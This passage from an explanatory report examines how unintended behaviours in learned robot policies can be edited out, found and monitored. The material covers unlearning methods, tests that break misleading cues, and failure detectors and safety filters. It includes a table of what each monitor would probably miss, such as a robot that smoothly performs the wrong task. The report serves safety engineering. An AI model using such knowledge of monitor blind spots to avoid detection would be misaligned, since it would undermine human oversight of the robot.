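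The unedited diffusion policy may also have had little to correct. At the moments where the bad demonstrations go wrong, it differed from the retrained policies about as much as they differed from each other. The result is therefore weak evidence that a fault in a diffusion policy is hard to remove. It is better evidence that the loss doesn't reliably show whether an edit has worked, which fits the earlier finding that a diffusion policy's loss can change a lot while its finished actions barely change.

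In a second diffusion experiment, run in simulation, the policies had a clearer fault. Li and colleagues trained them to push a T-shaped block, and 80 of the 286 demonstrations were mirror images that aimed at the wrong place. These policies succeeded in 57.9% of rollouts, against 72.6% for policies trained only on the clean data. Gradient ascent at the planned strength raised the loss on the bad demonstrations by 40–78%, but success rose by only 1.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Stronger gradient ascent raised success by 2.4 to 11.6 points in three policies, but it also raised the loss on the good demonstrations by 34–69%, and the auditor could still detect the bad ones.

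The team did not try redirection here because it needs frames in which the scene still looks like the clean data but the action is already wrong. In the mirrored demonstrations, the scene stops looking like the clean data at the same time as the action goes wrong. Only 3.65% of the frames qualified, below the 5% minimum the team had set.

### Removing a strategy, a response or a feature

Other methods start from a description of the fault instead of a list of demonstrations to delete. *Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) suppresses one of several strategies a policy has learned. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) suppresses an unwanted response to an instruction. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) suppresses features that accompany a particular kind of failure.

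| Method | What it removes | What it tries to keep | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A strategy, such as handing over a knife blade first | Imitation of the acceptable strategies | Diffusion policies and π0.5, in simulation and on real arms |
| Ranjan and Polyzou | A response, such as grasping the red cup when told to take the blue one | Actions and visual features on other data | OpenVLA and π0-FAST, on robot datasets and benchmarks |
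| Lee and colleagues | Carrying on as if the gripper held an object | Features that are active in successful rollouts | OpenVLA and π0.5, in simulation and on a real arm |

Wang and colleagues first label each demonstration with its strategy and train a small classifier to recognise the strategy from the policy's output or internal activations. They then fine-tune the policy so that the classifier assigns more probability to the acceptable set of strategies, $S$. If $q_i$ is the probability of strategy $i$, the loss on an unwanted demonstration is

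$$\mathcal L_{\text{redirect}}=-\log\sum_{i\in S}q_i$$

The correction falls from 1.20 to 0.11 as the acceptable share rises from 30% to 90%. The program applies it only while the classifier gives the unwanted strategy a probability below 50%, because once the arm has committed to a strategy, pushing it towards another mostly spoils the movement. An ordinary imitation loss on the acceptable demonstrations protects the policy's skill. The edit takes fewer than 500 training steps, and the developers discard the classifier afterwards.

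On four simulated tasks, unedited diffusion policies completed the task in the requested way in about 40% of rollouts on average. Editing raised this to 84%, close to the 88% achieved by policies retrained on filtered data. A laboratory without the original demonstrations can label the policy's own rollouts instead. On the T-block task, this raised success from 48% to 88%.

Both parts of the loss were necessary. In one task, a diffusion policy had to steer a four-legged robot along a requested route. The unedited policy took that route in 50% of rollouts. Further training on the acceptable demonstrations alone left the rate at 49%, and the redirection loss alone lowered it to 27%, because the robot often failed to reach the goal. With both parts, the robot took the requested route in 84.3% of rollouts. However, the edited policy reached the goal by either route in only 84.7% of rollouts,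 while the unedited policy always reached it.

On a real arm, edited diffusion policies completed three tasks in the requested way in 75–100% of rollouts. In a knife handover with π0.5, the policy was edited towards offering the handle first, but the robot did so in only 12 of 20 rollouts. It completed the handover in 15, so in three of those it presumably still offered the blade. Wang and colleagues say their method is not a certified safety layer.

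Ranjan and Polyzou edit the vision encoder first, then the component that connects it to the language model, and finally the upper layers of the language model. At each stage they raise the loss on the unwanted responses while penalising changes in the policy's behaviour on other data. On real-robot data, the edited OpenVLA had a task success rate of 78% and a safety violation rate of 5%. Gradient ascent had the same violation rate but only 40% task success. Editing the language model alone gave 74% success and 8% violations, so editing the vision encoder and connecting component as well brought a modest improvement.

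Their forgetting score rises whenever the policy becomes worse at reproducing the unwanted actions, so a higher score doesn't show that the policy now does something better. They leave real-robot tests to future work. Both of their policies produce actions as discrete symbols, so it is unknown whether the method would work with diffusion policies.

The failure that Lee and colleagues study is the one described earlier, in which the gripper closes on empty air and the arm then carries nothing to the destination. They use a sparse autoencoder to break down the activations that represent the camera image. For each feature, they take its peak activation in every rollout and average the peaks separately for successes, for failures of this kind and for other failures. The feature's score is

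$$s=\bar m_{\text{empty}}-\tfrac12\big(\bar m_{\text{success}}+\bar m_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where $\bar m_{\text{empty}}$ is the average for failures with an empty gripper. A feature with averages of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 for empty-gripper failures, successes and other failures scores 0.6. The team combines this score with similar ones and selects five features, each tied to a region of the image such as the gripper. It then trains the policy to activate these less and another five, associated with success, more.

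In simulation, feature editing reduced the share of rollouts with the fault from 70% to 44% for OpenVLA and from 40% to 22.9% for π0.5. Task success rose from 26% to 58% for OpenVLA and from 41.9% to 54.3% for π0.5. Gradient ascent on the failed rollouts made the fault more common in both policies and reduced success to 0% for OpenVLA and 4.8% for π0.5. In 50 real rollouts across the two policies, feature editing raised the share of successes without the fault by an average of 20 percentage points.

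This method needs only labelled rollouts, not a record of which demonstrations caused the problem. But the fault remained common, and all the tasks were pick-and-place. Since some features respond to grasping across many tasks, suppressing one could affect a task that nobody tested.

### Does the remaining trace matter?

If an operator has withdrawn consent for the use of their recordings, a detectable trace is a problem in itself. For safety, it matters only if it can affect what the robot does. Li and colleagues split the bad demonstrations into stages and compared the ACT policies' loss in each with that of retrained policies:

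| Stage of the bad demonstrations | Share of frames | Loss ratio before editing | Loss ratio after redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 46.6% | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Where the movement goes wrong | 8.6% | 0.26 | 1.07 |
| Just after | 7.8% | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| The rest | 37.0% | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Redirection removed the trace at the point where the movement goes wrong, and just over half of the remaining frames come from before the mistake, where a trace of the demonstration is probably harmless. The last stage is more worrying because the edited policy's actions there were 15.90 from a retrained policy's, hardly closer than the unedited policy's 16.51 and well above the floor of 7.27.

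The edited robot normally doesn't reach the late part of the bad movement because it no longer takes the wrong turn. If someone bumped the arm into a position from that part, however, the policy might well finish the movement. Twenty trials from ordinary starting positions would not reveal this, and neither would the overall detection score, which mixes harmless memories with harmful ones. A more useful safety test would start the robot partway through the bad movement to see whether it recovers.

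### What could bring the behaviour back

An unintended behaviour can persist when a policy keeps training on the data that taught it. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated robots that kept learning from several users' corrections. One harmful user had taught a delivery robot to prefer a particular gap in a wall. The robot took that gap 66 percentage points more often than a robot trained without this user. After eight further rounds of training with users who all preferred the other gap, the difference was still 10 points, because each training batch reused some of the harmful user's old corrections. Deleting these corrections lowered the difference to 1 point.

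Other people's corrections can also preserve a fault. If a user only nudges the robot, the recorded action is

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{robot}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{user}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the nudge. Suppose the robot has learned to release the cup 4 cm too far left, and a second operator nudges it 30% of the way back to the centre. The recording then shows a release 2.8 cm too far left. Deleting the first operator's data leaves this recording in place. No method that Pathak and Krishna tested fully removed a user's influence in this setting.

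Even retraining has to follow the original procedure to remove a user's influence. In experiments where users took full control to correct the robot, retraining on all the remaining corrections at once did not reproduce the policy that would have existed without the removed user. Repeating the remaining sessions in their original order did, to within random variation in training. These experiments used small networks and scripted users, but a generalist policy fine-tuned over several rounds could have the same problem.

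Compressing a policy to fit on a robot's computer can partly undo an edit, because rounding the weights may cancel small changes. When Ranjan and Polyzou rounded the edited OpenVLA's weights to 4 bits, its violation rate rose from 5% to 8%. In a version edited with gradient ascent, the same rounding raised the rate from 5% to 16%.

Further fine-tuning could also revive a fault. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* found that π0 quickly relearned tasks it seemed to have forgotten. That retraining used each task's full original dataset, but if unwanted behaviours return as easily, a few new recordings by an operator with the same bad habit might be enough. Developers could test for this by fine-tuning an edited policy and a retrained one on the same few bad demonstrations. If the fault appeared sooner in the edited policy,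 the edit had probably hidden some of the fault instead of removing it.

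## How can unintended behaviours be found before and during use?

Developers can find many shortcuts before use by changing one suspected cue at a time and recording what the robot does, including how it fails. Most of these behaviours do not show up in an ordinary success rate. Monitors can catch some failures while the robot is working, but would probably miss a robot that smoothly carries out the wrong task.

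### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate measures how often the robot reached the goal, not how it got there. *PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured success and safety separately for policies on seven simulated two-armed tasks. A rollout counted as safe only if it met every physical constraint, such as not poking an object with the gripper. When the task was to pick up two bottles, a diffusion policy succeeded in 67% of rollouts, but only 36% of its rollouts were safe. At least $67-36=31\%$ of all rollouts therefore succeeded but broke a safety constraint.

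Across all seven tasks, this policy averaged 45% success and 41% safe rollouts. Further training against the safety constraints raised these figures to 73% and 65%, so about a third of rollouts were still unsafe. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) also warn that unsafe behaviour can persist while the robot completes its tasks.

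Test scenes also tend to repeat the accidental cues of the training scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* points out that Libero's test tasks are its training tasks with the objects shifted too slightly for a person to see.

LIBERO-PRO therefore changed the objects, their positions, the instructions, the goals and the surroundings. Policies that had scored above 90% mostly collapsed when objects were moved. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded after the move, and π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. The robot's behaviour suggested that it was repeating learned movements with little regard for the objects or the instruction. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they took the bottle away, it grasped at the empty spot. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it made nearly the same movement as before.

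Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven things separately. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, give another group's results for the newer π0.5 on the same benchmark:

| What changed | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| Camera position | 15.8% | 72.0% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 76.6% |
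| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 86.5% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 96.1% |
| Background | 78.5% | 95.2% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 86.7% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 86.0% |

A policy can pass a rewording test by ignoring the instruction, so passing doesn't show that it understands language. Across the ten policies that Fei and colleagues tested, rewording the instruction did less harm on average than almost any other change. But when the researchers deleted the instruction, one version of OpenVLA did about as well as before on the object tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

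Newer policies cope better with disturbances, but their success rates still fall sharply. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies with 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, delayed commands and distracting text in the instruction. Success fell from 79–97% in normal conditions to 40–63% with disturbances. π0.5 did best in both, at 97.0% and 62.7%. GR00T-N1.7 and another policy both scored 95.0% in normal conditions, but with disturbances GR00T-N1.7 scored 57.4% and the other scored 49.7%.

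A drop in success in such a test doesn't prove that the policy relies on a shortcut. Strong motion blur cut π0.5's success to almost nothing, but blur also hides the cup's position, which any policy needs. To expose a shortcut, a test has to change the misleading cue without removing anything the policy needs.

### Breaking one correlation at a time

Tsagkas and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a real robot. In one of its four scenarios, 16 demonstrations showed the robot rotating a carrot by 90 degrees, and another 16 showed it moving a banana back by 5 cm. After fine-tuning π0.5's action module on these demonstrations, the researchers swapped which movement went with which object, for example by asking the robot to rotate the banana. Each trial could earn one point for touching the right object, one for making the right movement and one for completing the task.

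π0.5 scored 95.8% on the trained pairs and 38.2% on the swapped ones. A policy that always chose the right object and then always made the wrong movement would score 33.3%. That is nearly what happened, since in most swapped trials π0.5 did to each object whatever the demonstrations had done to it. Without the separate points, a developer might have put the failures down to clumsiness. The task itself wasn't too hard for the robot, because a policy that the researchers designed to handle objects and movements separately scored 91.7% on the swapped pairs.

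For the cup and saucer, a similar test could look like this:

| Change one thing | Right behaviour | Wrong outcome to count |
|---|---|---|
| Move the napkin | Cup on the saucer | Cup beside the napkin |
| Move the saucer | Cup on the saucer | Cup released at the saucer's old position |
| Lower the table | Cup on the saucer | Gripper closes at the old height |
| Ask for the spoon instead of the cup | Spoon on the saucer | Cup on the saucer |
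| Take the cup away | Robot stops | Gripper closes on air and the arm carries on |

Developers should write down the wrong outcomes before the first trial, so that nobody invents categories to fit the videos. They should also pair each altered trial with an unaltered one from the same starting position, as Chen and colleagues did in simulation. Suppose they run 30 pairs, each with one trial with the napkin in its usual place and one with it moved. The robot succeeds only with the napkin in its usual place in eight pairs, and both trials have the same result in the other 22. If the napkin's position made no difference, the probability that those eight pairs would all favour the same position would be $2\times(1/2)^8\approx0.8\%$.

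Changing one cue at a time can miss problems that arise only when two cues change together. Fei and colleagues propose a measure for this. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure then works out as

$$\Delta=\frac{s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}$$

Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time normally and 60% of the time with either change alone. If the two effects multiplied, it would succeed 40% of the time with both changes, and $\Delta$ would be zero. If it succeeds only 20% of the time, $\Delta$ is negative, and developers should test the combination further.

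To find copied habits, developers have to measure the robot's movement itself, including its speed, its contact forces and how long the arm stands still. Comparing these measurements with the demonstrations won't reveal an operator's pause if every demonstration contains it. It is better to compare them with what the task requires, for instance with how a person does it by hand.

### How many trials are enough?

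Suppose a bad outcome has probability $p$ in each trial. The chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives this result at least a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 20 trials the bound is 13.9%. In the demonstration-removal experiment, the retrained ACT policy succeeded in all 20 robot trials, but its true failure rate could still be almost 14%. Ruling out rarer outcomes takes many more trials:

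| Rate to rule out | Trials with no bad outcome | Trials with one bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

If each trial takes a minute, including putting the cup back, 299 trials take about five hours. Testing five altered scenes to the same standard takes about 25 hours. That is feasible for one task but not for the hundreds of tasks that a generalist policy might do.

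The bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Three hundred perfect rollouts with the napkin in its usual place don't test what the policy does when the napkin is moved. Well-chosen scenes can expose a strong shortcut quickly. If moving the napkin misleads the policy half the time, five trials with a moved napkin will show the problem at least once with probability $1-0.5^5\approx97\%$. It therefore makes sense to use the first trials to test many different changes, and to keep the long runs for outcomes that would be dangerous even if rare.

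### Detecting failures during use

Since no test covers every situation, developers also monitor the robot while it works. The simplest detectors use only the policy's actions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, exploit the overlap between successive action chunks. If a policy predicts 16 actions and executes eight, its next chunk covers the remaining eight moments again. Let $a_i$ be the old prediction for one of these moments, $a_i'$ the new one, $m$ the number of overlapping moments and $D$ the number of values in each action. The detector calculates

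$$\frac{1}{mD}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert a_i-a_i'\rVert^2$$

A large value means that the policy keeps changing its plan. A small network combines this value with the overall size of the chunk, the elapsed time and the task description to estimate the probability of failure. It learns from rollouts labelled as successes or failures.

On unseen simulated tasks, the detector scored a random failure higher than a random success 71–76% of the time (guessing would give 50%), using only the first quarter of each rollout. On a real humanoid robot, it classified 11 of 24 rollouts correctly, about chance level, while two rival detectors classified five and one correctly. This was a hard test because the detector had been trained entirely in simulation, on a different robot.

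False alarms are a practical problem too. Huang and colleagues use successful rollouts to set the alarm threshold so that, by default, at most 15% of similar successful rollouts trigger an alarm. If a robot failed in 50 of 1,000 rollouts, a 15% false alarm rate on the 950 successes would produce about 143 false alarms. Even if the detector caught all 50 failures, roughly three quarters of its alarms would be false. The threshold also doesn't guarantee a limit on how many failures the detector misses.

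Other detectors use the policy's internal activations. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used a sparse autoencoder to find features that match concepts such as "gripper near the bowl" or "about to close the gripper". Their monitor tracks how often each feature $j$ is active and how often it switches on and off. It combines these numbers, $z_j$, into a weighted sum, so each one's contribution to an alarm is simply

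$$w_j(z_j-\bar z_j)$$

where $w_j$ is its weight and $\bar z_j$ its average in successful rollouts. An operator can therefore see that the policy was about to close the gripper although the feature for being near the bowl was inactive.

In simulation, this monitor caught 99% of π0.5's failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successes. It ranked a random failure above a random success 99.1% of the time. On a real robot, it did so 60% to 84% of the time, depending on the task and the version of the monitor, and the main versions did not clearly beat guessing. In a cup-stacking task, the best version caught every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the early failures ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise.

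A third approach is to check whether the task is progressing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) combines a check for inconsistent actions with a vision-language model used to detect stalled progress. Neither part needs examples of failures. A model given the instruction could in principle detect that the robot is doing the wrong task, but it might have the same weakness as the reward model that could barely distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one.

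Developers can also make the system flag unfamiliar scenes, as the lookup table for grasping cups did when no stored image was close enough to the current one. This helps when somebody replaces the table the cups stand on, but it misses habits copied from the demonstrations, because those appear in familiar scenes.

### Overriding unsafe actions

A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it looks dangerous. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, trained one filter for several two-armed robots. Let $h(s)$ be the distance from the robot to an obstacle in state $s$, with negative values for overlap, and let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows action $a$. The safety value of a state is the smallest distance that will occur if the robot does its best to stay clear from then on:

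$$V(s)=\min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

If an arm is moving towards a glass 3 cm away too fast to stop in time, the distance between them is still positive, but the arm's value is negative. The filter uses a learned estimate of this value. When the estimate for a proposed action falls below zero, a second network supplies a safer movement.

In simulation, the filter reduced the share of rollouts with a collision from 64.1% to 39.8% on robots included in its training, and to 49.8% on a robot left out of it. Task success fell from 32.2% to 23.7% on the included robots and to 29.4% on the one left out. For one of the five robots, the filter made collisions slightly more common when that robot was left out of training. Tabbara and colleagues stress that a learned filter gives no formal guarantee. They tested the filter with a conventional motion planner that ignored the obstacle,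 so its effect on a diffusion policy is unknown. Each check took about 73 milliseconds, longer than the 40 milliseconds between commands, so a real robot would need faster hardware or slower control.

The researchers did not test these monitors and filters on copied habits or shortcuts as such. Judging by how they work, one would expect the following:

| Safeguard | Could catch | Would probably miss |
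|---|---|---|
| Action detector | Dithering and sudden large corrections | A smooth movement to the napkin |
| Internal-feature detector | Failures like those it learned from | New kinds of failure, and habits that also occur in successes |
| Progress check | A robot that has stopped for good | A similar but wrong goal |
| Unfamiliar-scene flag | A new table or a strange object | Copied habits, and shortcuts that show in familiar scenes |
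| Safety filter | An approaching collision | The wrong drawer, the wrong saucer or a needless pause |

A robot that fluently performs the wrong task is the hardest case for all of these methods. If it smoothly opens the wrong drawer, its movements are consistent, the scene is familiar, and it hits nothing. Its internal features for approaching, grasping and pulling may also look normal. The most promising safeguard is probably a check that does not depend on the policy, such as using a separate camera to record which objects moved and comparing them with the instruction. Similarly, a timer could catch needless pauses.

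### What to test again after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning produces a new policy, so 300 clean trials of the old one no longer support the 1% bound. Yadav and colleagues' three tests, which cover the new task in familiar and varied conditions as well as some old tasks, are a good start, but they mainly measure task completion. A fuller check would include:

- *The new task's cues.* Developers should repeat the swap tests for everything that stayed the same in the new demonstrations, such as the napkin, the camera and the table height.
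- *Old tasks with similar movements.* Habits could carry over to these, so developers need to count pauses there as well as successes.
- *The monitors.* Fine-tuning can change what an internal feature responds to and how large normal actions are, so the alarm thresholds need fresh rollouts.
- *The safety filter.* A policy that moves differently can bring the arm into states on which nobody trained or tested the filter.
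- *The version that runs on the robot.* Rounding an edited policy's weights partly brought back its unsafe behaviour in one experiment, so developers should test the compressed policy.

Some direct evidence suggests that monitors don't transfer well between policies. Huang and colleagues trained their action detector on GR00T rollouts and applied it to π0.5, where it ranked failures above successes 58–70% of the time, depending on the kind of task. A detector trained on π0.5's own rollouts did so 74% of the time on unseen tasks. Two versions of one policy should differ less than π0.5 and GR00T do, but developers can't assume that a threshold set for the old version still works for the new one.

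Running the old and new policies from the same starting positions reduces the number of trials needed to compare them, because only the pairs with different outcomes help show which is better. This comparison can show that fine-tuning made something worse, but developers still need many trials to show that a dangerous outcome is rare.

### What the safety rules require

In the European Union, changing a robot's behaviour can also have legal consequences. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the amendment makes the Machinery Regulation, rather than the EU's AI Act, the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The stated reason, quoted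 in the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, is that applying both laws together might lead to overlaps.

The detailed AI requirements are still to come. In *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, the testing company Intertek expects them in delegated acts, which are rules the European Commission adopts under powers granted by an existing law. The requirements would probably affect a learned safety filter more directly than a policy that only puts cups on saucers, but the whole robot must meet the general safety requirements in both cases.

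The rule most relevant to fine-tuning is the one on modifications. According to *EU Machinery Regulation*, by the certification company Nemko, the rule covers changes that the original manufacturer did not foresee and that affect the machine's compliance, for example by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a full conformity assessment and a new CE marking. A laboratory that uses 50 demonstrations to fine-tune a robot it bought might therefore legally become the robot's manufacturer. Much would depend on whether the original manufacturer had foreseen this kind of training. To judge whether fine-tuning has increased an existing risk, the laboratory would need to count each kind of failure before and after fine-tuning.

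ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Kim and colleagues list it among the protocols for physical safety, but they leave revalidation for different robot bodies to future research.
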